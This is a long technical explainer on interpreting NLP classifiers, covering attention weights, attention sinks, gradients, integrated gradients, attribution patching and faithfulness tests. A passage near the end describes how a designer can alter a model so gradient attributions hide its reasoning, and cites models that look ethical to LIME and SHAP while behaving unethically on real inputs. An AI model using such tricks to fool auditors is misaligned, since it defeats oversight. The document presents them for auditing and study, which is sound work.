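| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, own weights | Simple, recurrent network's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
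|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversarial network's weights mostly hurt its performance. Because the test applies the weights in a different network, it shows which words are useful for the task but does not establish that the recurrent network relied on them. The adversarial network performs well with weights that are useless to the simple one, presumably because the adversarial network's encoder has put the relevant information in other positions.

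Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also concluded that their own adversarially trained models are a reason for caution for anyone seeking the one faithful explanation. "Attention is not Explanation" and their reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", therefore disagree less than their titles suggest about whether attention weights show what a classifier relied on.

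Attention weights may fail to show which words mattered even on tasks where the network needs attention to predict well. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) found five medical tasks on which attention greatly improved a recurrent network's AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.83 for deaths within a year, and from 0.66 to 0.79 for complications after knee surgery. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients was still only 0.24 to 0.49.

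### The surgical-intervention argument

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) go further in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, using philosophy of science to argue that attention weights cannot causally explain an output and that no better experiment would change this. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, a causal explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different, and only surgical interventions can establish that. In their reading, an intervention is surgical if every variable other than the target stays the same. Attention weights depend on all the earlier layers, and so does the output, so they conclude that nobody can intervene on the weights while holding everything else constant.

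This requirement is stricter than the definition of an intervention, which fixes one variable and lets everything downstream of it respond. Upstream variables keep their values because effects only flow downstream. Jain and Wallace intervened in this way when they computed the encoder's activations once, replaced the attention weights, and recomputed the output from the same activations.

Those activations are a confounder because they affect both the attention weights and the output, so observed correlations are a poor basis for inferring the effect of attention. Intervening on the weights solves this problem.

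Grimsley and colleagues present a diagram in which one variable affects another only through intermediate ones. They object that changing the first variable does not change the last if the intermediate ones are held constant. But this is true of every effect that occurs only through intermediate variables. By the same standard, coffee could not explain tiredness if it caused tiredness only by reducing sleep. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to causal abstraction, recommends systematically changing a network's components to identify causes.

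Changing attention weights raises two difficulties. First, the new weights may be a combination that the network never produces. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this objection, which is a case of the problem with strange inputs. Second, the weights must add up to one, and changing one alone breaks that rule. If an investigator sets the full stop's weight to zero and leaves the others as they are, the logit stays at 2.0. If they rescale the others, as Serrano and Smith did, it rises to 4.0. Removing the attention to the full stop is therefore a well-defined intervention only once the investigator says what happens to the other weights.

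Grimsley and colleagues are right on the narrower point that an experiment on attention weights measures the effect of the weights. It cannot by itself support a claim about the words, because the activations being weighted already mix information from several of them.

### When the question is about words

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this mixing is a reason to leave attention out of such explanations. They observe that most researchers who present attention weights want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that these researchers usually write for developers, who need a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as gradient-based scores and deletion, are designed to answer that question. They cover the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one point within it.

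Bastings and Filippova respond to the usual defence of attention, its convenience, by noting that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could report them instead.

Their argument is about whether the method fits the goal, and they report no new experiment. They acknowledge that saliency methods can be unreliable and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense. The argument succeeds against using attention to measure word importance, but it leaves open the study of what attention does inside the network, which they call a perfectly justified research goal.

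### Twelve layers of weights

Almost all the evidence so far comes from recurrent networks with one set of attention weights. BERT has 144 sets, and getting one number per word means combining them. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can produce very different explanations. In their example review, both methods ranked "popular" as the most important word, while neither LIME nor any of the gradient-based methods did.

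Mixing is also worse in a transformer, because every layer passes information between tokens. Suppose that in the last layer the special marker gives 0.9 of its attention to the position of "good" and 0.1 to the position of "not". The position of "good" may have taken in a lot of information from "not" in an earlier layer, so these weights don't show that "good" matters nine times as much as "not".

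Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the words. Each layer also passes on a copy of a token's own earlier activations, so the method treats half of each new activation as coming from that copy and half from attention. It then multiplies the layers together:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁, with Â = ½A + ½I,

where A is one layer's table of weights, usually averaged over heads, and I stands for the copy. If the position of "good" gave 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, it now counts as 0.4 "not" and 0.6 "good". If the position of "not" attended only to itself, then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 of what the marker receives through attention traces back to "not", instead of 0.1.

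Rollout corrects for mixing but uses only the attention weights. It leaves out the values, the other operations in each layer and the final classification layer, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. In the toy classifier, which has one layer and no copies, rollout gives the original weights, so the full stop still ranks first.

Attention patterns can also be nearly the same when the outputs differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a certain word. In cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, its attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a single head that behaves differently, but average attention would not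 have revealed why the model failed.

### Attention sinks

The toy classifier's full stop resembles an **attention sink**, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many positions, whatever the text is about. Attention sinks are common in real transformers, and in language models the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks at language tags and punctuation marks in a translation model, and notes that BERT attends heavily to its separator token.

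One explanation is that attention weights must add up to one even when a head has nothing useful to contribute. The head can then put its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, made this precise. If a head gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to a sink, the size of its output is at most δ, and no token's value is larger than V, then

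size of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink token, its output has a size of at most 0.1, and the other tokens' value vectors have sizes of at most 3. The sink's value vector can then have a size of at most about 0.26. A head can thus add almost nothing to the model's computation by attending very heavily to a token with a small value vector.

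Besides attention sinks with near-zero values, Fesser and colleagues describe broadcasting sinks, which have values of ordinary size and send roughly the same update to every position that attends to them. The two kinds look alike in the attention weights, but they can be distinguished by intervention. Setting the value of a near-zero sink to zero hardly changed the network's final activations, whereas doing so for a broadcasting sink changed them substantially.

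Removing attention to a sink was also disruptive even when the sink's value was near zero, much as removing the full stop changes the toy classifier's logit. These experiments show that both kinds exist, but they used vision transformers and small artificial tasks, so they don't show how common each kind is in text classifiers.

Research on language models suggests the same thing, but not conclusively. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) cites evidence that attending to the first position effectively turns heads off. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), many of the heads involved do little for the task, yet removing the start-of-text marker can badly damage a model trained to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026), however, mentions recent work in which the attention sink carries global information that shapes the output. An analyst who sees a heavily weighted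 first token or separator therefore cannot tell from the weights whether it contributes anything.

### From viewing heads to changing them

Researchers have responded by intervening on attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the shift from early pictures, in which some heads seemed to link verbs to their objects, to experiments that disable a head and measure the loss. In 2019, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and found that most heads contributed little. The patching experiments described earlier also intervene on heads, and they have the same problem that other heads may compensate.

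A head's importance can also vary with the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on the language model Llama-2-7B, in which disabling a head made no difference on Wikipedia articles but could make one on computer code. The paper therefore uses a head's values and outputs, as well as its attention weights, to determine whether it is inactive. Pictures of attention are still useful for deciding which heads to test.

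### What an analyst may claim

An analyst may always cite attention weights to describe the computation, provided they name the layer and head, or say how they combined weights from several. In the toy classifier, the full stop received half the attention, but we would need more evidence to say that the classifier relied on it.

An analyst who claims that the weights mattered to a prediction should change them and report the effect on the logit, along with what happened to any weight removed. Retraining the network with equal weights is a useful first check on whether the task needs learned attention. If accuracy hardly falls, there is little reason to expect the learned weights to identify important words. Even a large fall is not enough to establish that they do, as the clinical notes showed.

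A claim about words also requires that each position still mainly represents its own word. This is most likely to hold when attention acts directly on separate words, and least likely in the upper layers of a transformer. The analyst can test it by comparing the effect of deleting a word from the text with the effect of setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others. In the toy classifier, the two changes are equivalent. If their effects differ widely in a real network, the word has influenced other positions, or its position holds information from other words. The analyst should then report the effect of deleting or replacing the word instead of its attention weight.

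When the two results agree, the analyst should show each word's attention weight multiplied by what its value adds to the logit. In the toy classifier, these products equal the scores from replacing each word with a neutral one.

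## What gradients measure, and how they relate to interventions

Multiplying a word's attention weight by its value works only in a network simple enough to have one weight and one value per word. Gradients give comparable scores for any network that an investigator can run on their own machine, because a single backward pass from the logit to the embeddings computes the gradient for every token. A gradient also measures the effect of an intervention, but the intervention is infinitely small.

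### Between the words

Suppose each token in the toy classifier has an embedding of two numbers, its value and the natural logarithm of its strength. "Superb" is (3, 0.69), "dull" is (−1, 0.69), "but" is (0, 0) and the full stop is (0, 1.61). The gradient of the logit at "superb" is (1.0, 2.6). Raising its value from 3 to 3.01 would raise the logit by 0.01, and raising the logarithm of its strength by 0.01 would raise the logit by about 0.026.

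The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change to the network's input embeddings, but nobody can make that change by editing a text. BERT's vocabulary is a set of about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, and no text contains a token that lies between them. How well the gradient predicts the effect of replacing one word with another depends on how the output changes between the two words' embeddings.

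Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two words' embeddings gives an estimate of the effect of replacing one word with the other. HotFlip, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* covers, uses such estimates to search for token changes that make a classifier err. "Awful" has the embedding (−3, 2.08), so the estimate for replacing "superb" with it is 1.0 × (−6) + 2.6 × 1.39 = −2.4, while the actual change is −10.125. The estimate is poor because the gradient is computed at "superb", where extra attention to that position raises the logit, which is no longer true once the word there is negative.

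### From gradients to word scores

Since a real embedding has hundreds of numbers, its gradient does too, and the investigator has to reduce them to one score per token. If e is the list of all the embeddings in the text and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the common formulas are

gradient norm = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

gradient times input = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

integrated gradients = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

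The norm is usually the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. Gradient times input gives the rate at which the logit changes as the investigator scales the token's whole embedding up or down. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline e′, often a list of zeros, to the actual text.

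The table gives these scores for "Dull but superb." In the columns marked "fixed", the attention weights keep their original values. In the columns marked "free", scaling an embedding also scales the logarithm of the token's strength, so the weights change. The last column gives the actual fall in the logit when one embedding is set to zero and the network recomputes its attention.

| Token | Gradient norm, free | Gradient × input, fixed | Gradient × input, free | Integrated gradients, free | Actual fall |
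|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.72 | −1.0 | −1.97 | −1.71 | −1.33 |
| but | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 2.79 | +3.0 | +4.80 | +4.44 | +3.11 |
| full stop | 2.69 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.73 | −1.33 |
| Sum | | 2.0 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 0.44 |

With attention fixed, gradient times input gives "superb" a score of +3.0 and "dull" a score of −1.0. Replacing these words with neutral ones of equal strength changed the logit by −3.0 and +1.0. The sizes match because the logit is linear in each value when the attention weights are fixed, so the slope at any point determines the whole change. The signs are opposite because the score measures the word's contribution and the replacement removes it.

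When attention is free to change, the logit is no longer linear, and the score of +4.80 for "superb" overstates the actual fall of 3.11. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, make the same distinction between fixed and free attention when they test word scores, perturbing the words once with the original attention weights and once with recomputed ones. Fixed attention isolates the content that each word carries, while recomputed attention also includes how the attention weights change after an edit.

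The gradient norm is almost the same for the full stop and "superb". It measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes at a position and has no sign, so it cannot show whether the word there supported the label.

### The baseline and the sum

Integrated gradients have a property called **completeness**, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline:

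Σ scoreᵢ = f(e) − f(e′).

In the toy classifier, the zero embedding happens to be the embedding of "but", so the baseline is the text "but but but but", which has a logit of 0. The scores therefore add up to 2.0. The baseline is a counterfactual input, and the scores explain why the classifier's output on the original text differs from its output on the baseline.

No text has all-zero embeddings in a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend an all-zero baseline for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Choosing a baseline is easier for images, because a black image is a valid input with nothing in it.

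Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the line. With m = 1, the only point is the text itself, so the result is gradient times input, and the scores add up to 1.22. With m = 4, they add up to 1.83. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5% of the correct sum, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. Comparing the sum with the difference in outputs helps check whether m is large enough, but not whether the baseline was a sensible choice.

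They also applied the method to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question asks for. "How many" received high scores for numerical answers, as one would hope, but "charles" received a high score for yes/no answers. An obvious experiment is to replace the name with another and see whether the prediction changes.

### Saturation

Gradients can miss a word when small changes to the input no longer affect the output. In the earlier example of a comment with two insults, the classifier was f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). With both insults present, the sum is 2, and lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.99 leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with this behaviour to show that deleting one input at a time fails in the same way.

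Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) give each insult 0.5. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each word's gradient is 1 over the first half, where the sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. These attributions equal the Shapley values, but the two methods can differ. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

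Probabilities also saturate. The gradient of a two-class probability p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.0025 at a logit of 6. The logit is therefore the better output to explain when using gradients, too.

### When the slope predicts a real change

The same reasoning applies to activations inside the network. **Attribution patching** estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the gradient at an activation m by the change δ that the patch would make. Taylor's theorem gives the error:

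f(m + δ) − f(m) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The estimate g·δ is good if the patch is small or if the later layers respond to it in a nearly straight line.

The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the investigator tests. The computation saved compared with exact patching matters most when testing individual neurons and when working with large language models.

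When "awful" replaced "superb" in the toy classifier, patching the new attention weights into the original text raised the logit by 4.875. Attribution patching gives exactly 4.875 if the weights are the mediator, because the logit is linear in them. If the mediator is the logarithm of the third token's strength, the estimate is 2.6 × 1.39 = 3.60, although the actual effect is still 4.875. The error comes from the softmax, which turns strengths into weights that add up to one.

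Larger errors occur when attention is saturated. If one token has 99.9% of the attention, a small change in its strength barely alters its weight, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could redirect all the attention elsewhere. *AtP* (2024) shows that attribution patching misses many important components for this reason. It fixes this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps that follow. In the toy classifier, this gives the correct value of 4.875.

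Early evidence on the accuracy of attribution patching was discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as attribution patching doubling the true effects. But an R² of 0.27 implies a correlation of about 0.52, so the slope would also be near one half if the estimated and exact effects had the same spread. The errors may therefore be mostly scatter rather than consistent doubling.

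Attribution patching is much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The errors came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and the curvature at the patched component itself predicted almost none of the error.

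Zhang and Wang therefore compute the term ½ δᵀHδ with one more backward pass. On a task about comparing numbers, adding the term reduced the error for Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.6%. For Pythia-410M on a task about people's names, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a single correction. Splitting that patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%. On factual questions, five steps reduced the same model's error only from 69% to 64%.

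A large value of this term relative to the estimate is also a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large, so the flag is best used to choose which components to patch exactly.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that attribution patching's errors for many components on one text tend to have the same sign. They measure a sample of components exactly by patching them, take the median error and add it to the remaining estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Each component's error also tends to recur across similar texts. Corrections learned from earlier texts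 reduced the error in estimated average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%.

### Rules written for transformers

Other methods replace the gradient with a different rule for passing scores backwards. **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs to each layer, aiming to keep the total constant. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that the method reduces to gradient times input if every activation function is piecewise linear. Softmax and the normalisation steps that rescale a transformer's activations are not piecewise linear, so transformers need additional rules.

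Holding the attention weights constant during the backward pass is a simple example. In the toy classifier, this gives scores of +3.0 and −1.0, which add up to the logit, whereas the ordinary gradient gives scores that add up to 1.22. The rule divides the logit cleanly by leaving out each word's effect on attention, which someone may need if they want to know what happens when a word changes.

AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to transformers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used it as a strong baseline on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues mention two related methods from 2025. Relevance patching replaces the gradients in attribution patching with propagation coefficients, and interaction-aware backpropagation corrects the flow of gradients through softmax and normalisation. Interaction-aware backpropagation was less accurate than plain attribution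 patching for individual components on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tasks, but its designers intended it for finding connections between components.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. For each token in a layer, it computes

scoreᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × Σ w_c vᵢ_c),

where λᵢ reflects the attention to the token, vᵢ_c is one number in the information it contributes, and w_c is the gradient of the output with respect to the corresponding number in the layer's attention output. With the toy classifier's attention weights as λ, "superb" gets 3.0 and "dull" gets 0. The maximum removes every negative score, so the method cannot reveal which words counted against a label. Huang and Chan also replace the attention weights with a less concentrated version, which makes the scores more evenly spread but moves them further from the network's actual computation.

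### Gradients along a concept

TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors, applies gradients to concepts. The investigator collects examples with and without a concept, records their activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to separate them. The probe supplies a direction v in which the concept becomes more pronounced. For each text in a class, the investigator then computes

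v · ∂f/∂h,

where h is the text's activations at that layer and f is the logit of the class. The TCAV score is the share of texts for which this number is positive.

This is an infinitely small version of the concept replacements described earlier, and it has two additional weaknesses. The score counts how often the effect is positive, regardless of its size, so a concept that raises every logit by a negligible amount gets the maximum score of 1.0. The concept's direction can also include other concepts. Suppose a network represents restaurant reviews by their food and service ratings, and the classifier's output is 2 × food. Good food is more common where the service is good, so the direction from the average review with bad service to the average one with good service is (0.6, 1). The gradient is (2, 0), so its dot product with this direction is 1.2 for every review, and service gets a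 score of 1.0 although it doesn't affect the output.

A well-fitted probe would find (0, 1) in this example and give the correct answer, but real networks rarely store correlated concepts this separately. An investigator can check a TCAV result by moving the activations a realistic distance along the concept direction and measuring the change in the logit, using the same controls as for any other concept replacement.

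### Is a gradient a causal effect?

Researchers disagree about how gradients relate to interventions partly because they have different causal graphs in mind. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) treats the network itself as a structural causal model. The individual causal effect of setting input i to a new value is the new output minus the old one. If the new value differs from the old by a tiny amount ε, dividing the effect by ε gives the gradient. This holds only if the inputs do not cause one another, which is true of the numbers fed into a classifier that reads a finished text.

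Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure an input's average effect. They set the input to a chosen value, average the output over the values of the other inputs, and subtract the average of that result over all settings of the input. They prefer this to integrated gradients because of examples such as y = ab. From a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients give a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b = 5, but about 51 when b = 100. They call this misleading because a has the same value and baseline in both cases.

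The objection is unconvincing for explanations of a single prediction. Raising a from 2 to 3 raises y by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so the individual effect of a depends on b. The average effect better summarizes how the network treats a in general, but it would hide how "not" changes the effect of "good".

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to inputs that influence each other, and separates direct from indirect effects. This requires a causal graph of how the text or data was produced, to specify those influences. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that gradient methods are causal only under assumptions about how the data was generated. As with other interventions, only claims about what a writer would have written require such assumptions.

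### Choosing a baseline

A common objection to integrated gradients is that the scores change with the baseline. If the baseline for the toy classifier is its mask token, with a strength of 1 and a value of −2, instead of zeros, the logit for four masks is −10. The scores must then add up to 12, and "but" gets about +1.7 because it is less negative than a mask. In the two-insult example, a baseline that already contains the first insult gives both words a score of zero.

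These changes are a serious problem for anyone who reports the scores without the baseline. They are less of an objection to the method, because every causal effect depends on the alternative it is measured against. Shrikumar and colleagues advise investigators to ask what they want to measure differences against. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, list zeros, padding, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines for language models. They also describe a variant that follows a curved path close to the embeddings of real words, so that less of the path lies in regions that no text reaches, though investigators still have to justify their choice of baseline.

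### Gradients that hide what a classifier does

Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that an adversary can produce almost any pattern of attribution scores with negligible changes to the predictions. The toy classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose its designer replaces each value v with

v − sin(2πv)/(2π).

Every word in the examples has a value that is a multiple of one half, where the sine is zero, so all the texts get exactly the same logits as before. But the slope of the new function is 1 − cos(2πv), which is zero at every whole number. With attention fixed, gradient times input now gives both "superb" and "dull" a score of zero.

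Integrated gradients from a zero baseline still give +3.0 and −1.0, since the function has the same values at both ends of the path. But a designer could manipulate them in other cases by changing the output around a baseline that corresponds to no text. Methods that remove words have a similar weakness. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* cites work on models that appear ethical on the altered inputs used by LIME and SHAP but behave unethically on real ones.

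Deception is less of a risk for a developer examining their own classifier than for an auditor examining someone else's, because ordinary training isn't designed to deceive. The auditor can replace words with other real words and compare the outputs. To falsify the result, a designer would have to change how the classifier behaves on realistic texts, which is what the auditor wants to know about.

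### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. They consider a user who looks only at the attribution scores and wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature changes within a given distance of its present value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The theorem has these conditions:

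- The attribution method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the range that the question covers.
- The possible models include every function that behaves as either hypothesis describes within that range and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

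Under these conditions, any rule for deciding from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is present. Each probability is for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

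The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, one model might return x, and another might return 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. At the input, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling, but both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives both a score of 1.

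The plain gradient does distinguish these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. This guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as replacing a word.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods may still usually do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. They tested no text classifiers, and their proof assumes continuous features, although they say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

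Even with words that are simply present or absent, the scores do not determine what a deletion would do. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each of two words 0.5 in all these classifiers:

| Classifier | Score of each word | Fall in output when one word is removed |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients do, is not enough to answer questions about behaviour near the input. Some accounts overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, showing that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated,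 because equally good models may rely on different features. This conflict matters for claims about which words are important for a task, but much less for explaining one trained classifier.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Continuous features can require many runs. In their example with ten pixels, detecting sensitivity with over 90% reliability takes about 20,000 runs. Checking whether one particular word swap changes a text classifier's label takes only two runs.

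## Comparing attention, gradients and interventions as word scores

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods of scoring the words in one film review sentence, all applied to the same BERT classifier. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacted to famous names would not know which method to believe. The true scores are unknown, so every test of a scoring method needs a substitute for them.

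### Deleting or keeping the top words

The most common substitute is the effect of removing words. Let x be the text, r the words with the highest scores, and f the probability of the predicted label. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, made two measures standard:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words should greatly weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should preserve it. Some researchers reverse the sufficiency score so that higher is better. This kind of sufficiency applies to a whole explanation, whereas Balkır and colleagues defined sufficiency for a single word.

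In the toy classifier's review, "Dull but superb.", attention ranks the full stop first and gradient times input ranks "superb" first. With deletion, the two choices give:

| Top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| superb | 0.66 | −0.12 |

The negative values occur because deleting the full stop raises the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.98, and "superb" alone raises it to almost 1. Researchers usually repeat the measurement for several sizes of r and report an average or the area under the curve.

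### Which tests favour deletion

If r is a single word, its comprehensiveness is its leave-one-out score. A method that ranks words by leave-one-out deletion therefore always gets the best possible result if the test removes words in the same way. Lyu and colleagues consider this the most fundamental problem with such tests, because the tests use one explanation method as the ground truth for judging the others. Lyu and colleagues also cite work showing that a search algorithm can find the words that score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

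The advantage of leave-one-out deletion can disappear when r contains several words. In the earlier example of a comment with two insults, every word has a leave-one-out score of zero. If the comment has ten words, breaking ties at random gives a 1 in 45 chance of ranking the two insults highest, whereas ranking by Shapley values always puts them first.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote ten published measures in a common notation and proved that one set of scores would be the best on all of them. These scores must meet the condition that whenever one group of words has a larger total score than another, removing it has at least as large an effect. They present these scores as a theoretical ground truth, but the condition covers only the effects of removing words. Such scores also may not exist. If removing either of two words changes the output but removing both does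 not, no set of non-negative scores can meet the condition.

A high comprehensiveness score is weak evidence that deletion identifies the words a classifier relied on better than gradients do. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what removing words does, but that person can simply remove the words and observe the effect.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues ran their experiment with damaged images as part of a test called remove and retrain. The investigator removes each method's top-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new classifier, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new classifier was trained on altered inputs, the fall can no longer be explained by the inputs being unfamiliar.

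Lyu and colleagues object that retraining produces a different classifier from the one being explained. Suppose every negative review in a dataset contains both "refund" and "broken", and the original classifier relies only on "refund". A faithful method ranks "refund" first. When that word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "broken" and is just as accurate, so the method fails the test. Retraining does not favour deletion by construction, but it measures which words carry information about the label, and a given classifier may ignore some of that information.

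### Agreement with human highlights

Some datasets include highlights of the words that people chose as reasons for the label. Researchers often compare a method's ranking with these highlights by **average precision**. They go down the ranking and, at each highlighted word, record the share of words so far that are highlighted. The score is the average of these shares. If only "superb" is highlighted in the toy review, gradient times input scores 1.0 because it ranks that word first, while attention scores at most 0.5 because it ranks the full stop first.

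Low agreement with people can mean that the method is unfaithful or that the classifier does not reason as people do. If a classifier relies on "the", a faithful method should highlight it, even if people would not. Agreement with people therefore measures plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty found near-zero correlations between faithfulness and human highlights for both attention and gradients.

### Planting a shortcut

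An investigator can also create a classifier whose reasons are known. Bastings and colleagues did so in five steps:

1. They chose a type of shortcut and invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the data.
2. They copied some real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, set each label according to the shortcut, and added the copies to the data, which made it 20% larger.
3. They trained one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
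4. They tested both on new texts containing the shortcut. The first classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second 50%, so the planted tokens must have decided the label.
5. They ranked the words in these texts with each method and checked whether the planted tokens came first.

With k planted tokens that matter in each text, the measure is

precision = average of (planted tokens among the top k words) / k.

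They planted three types of shortcut. In the first, a single token decided the label. In the second, a token decided it only when a second special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided it. The last two resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone is not very informative. The table gives the precision on SST-2, a set of short film review sentences, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

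| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
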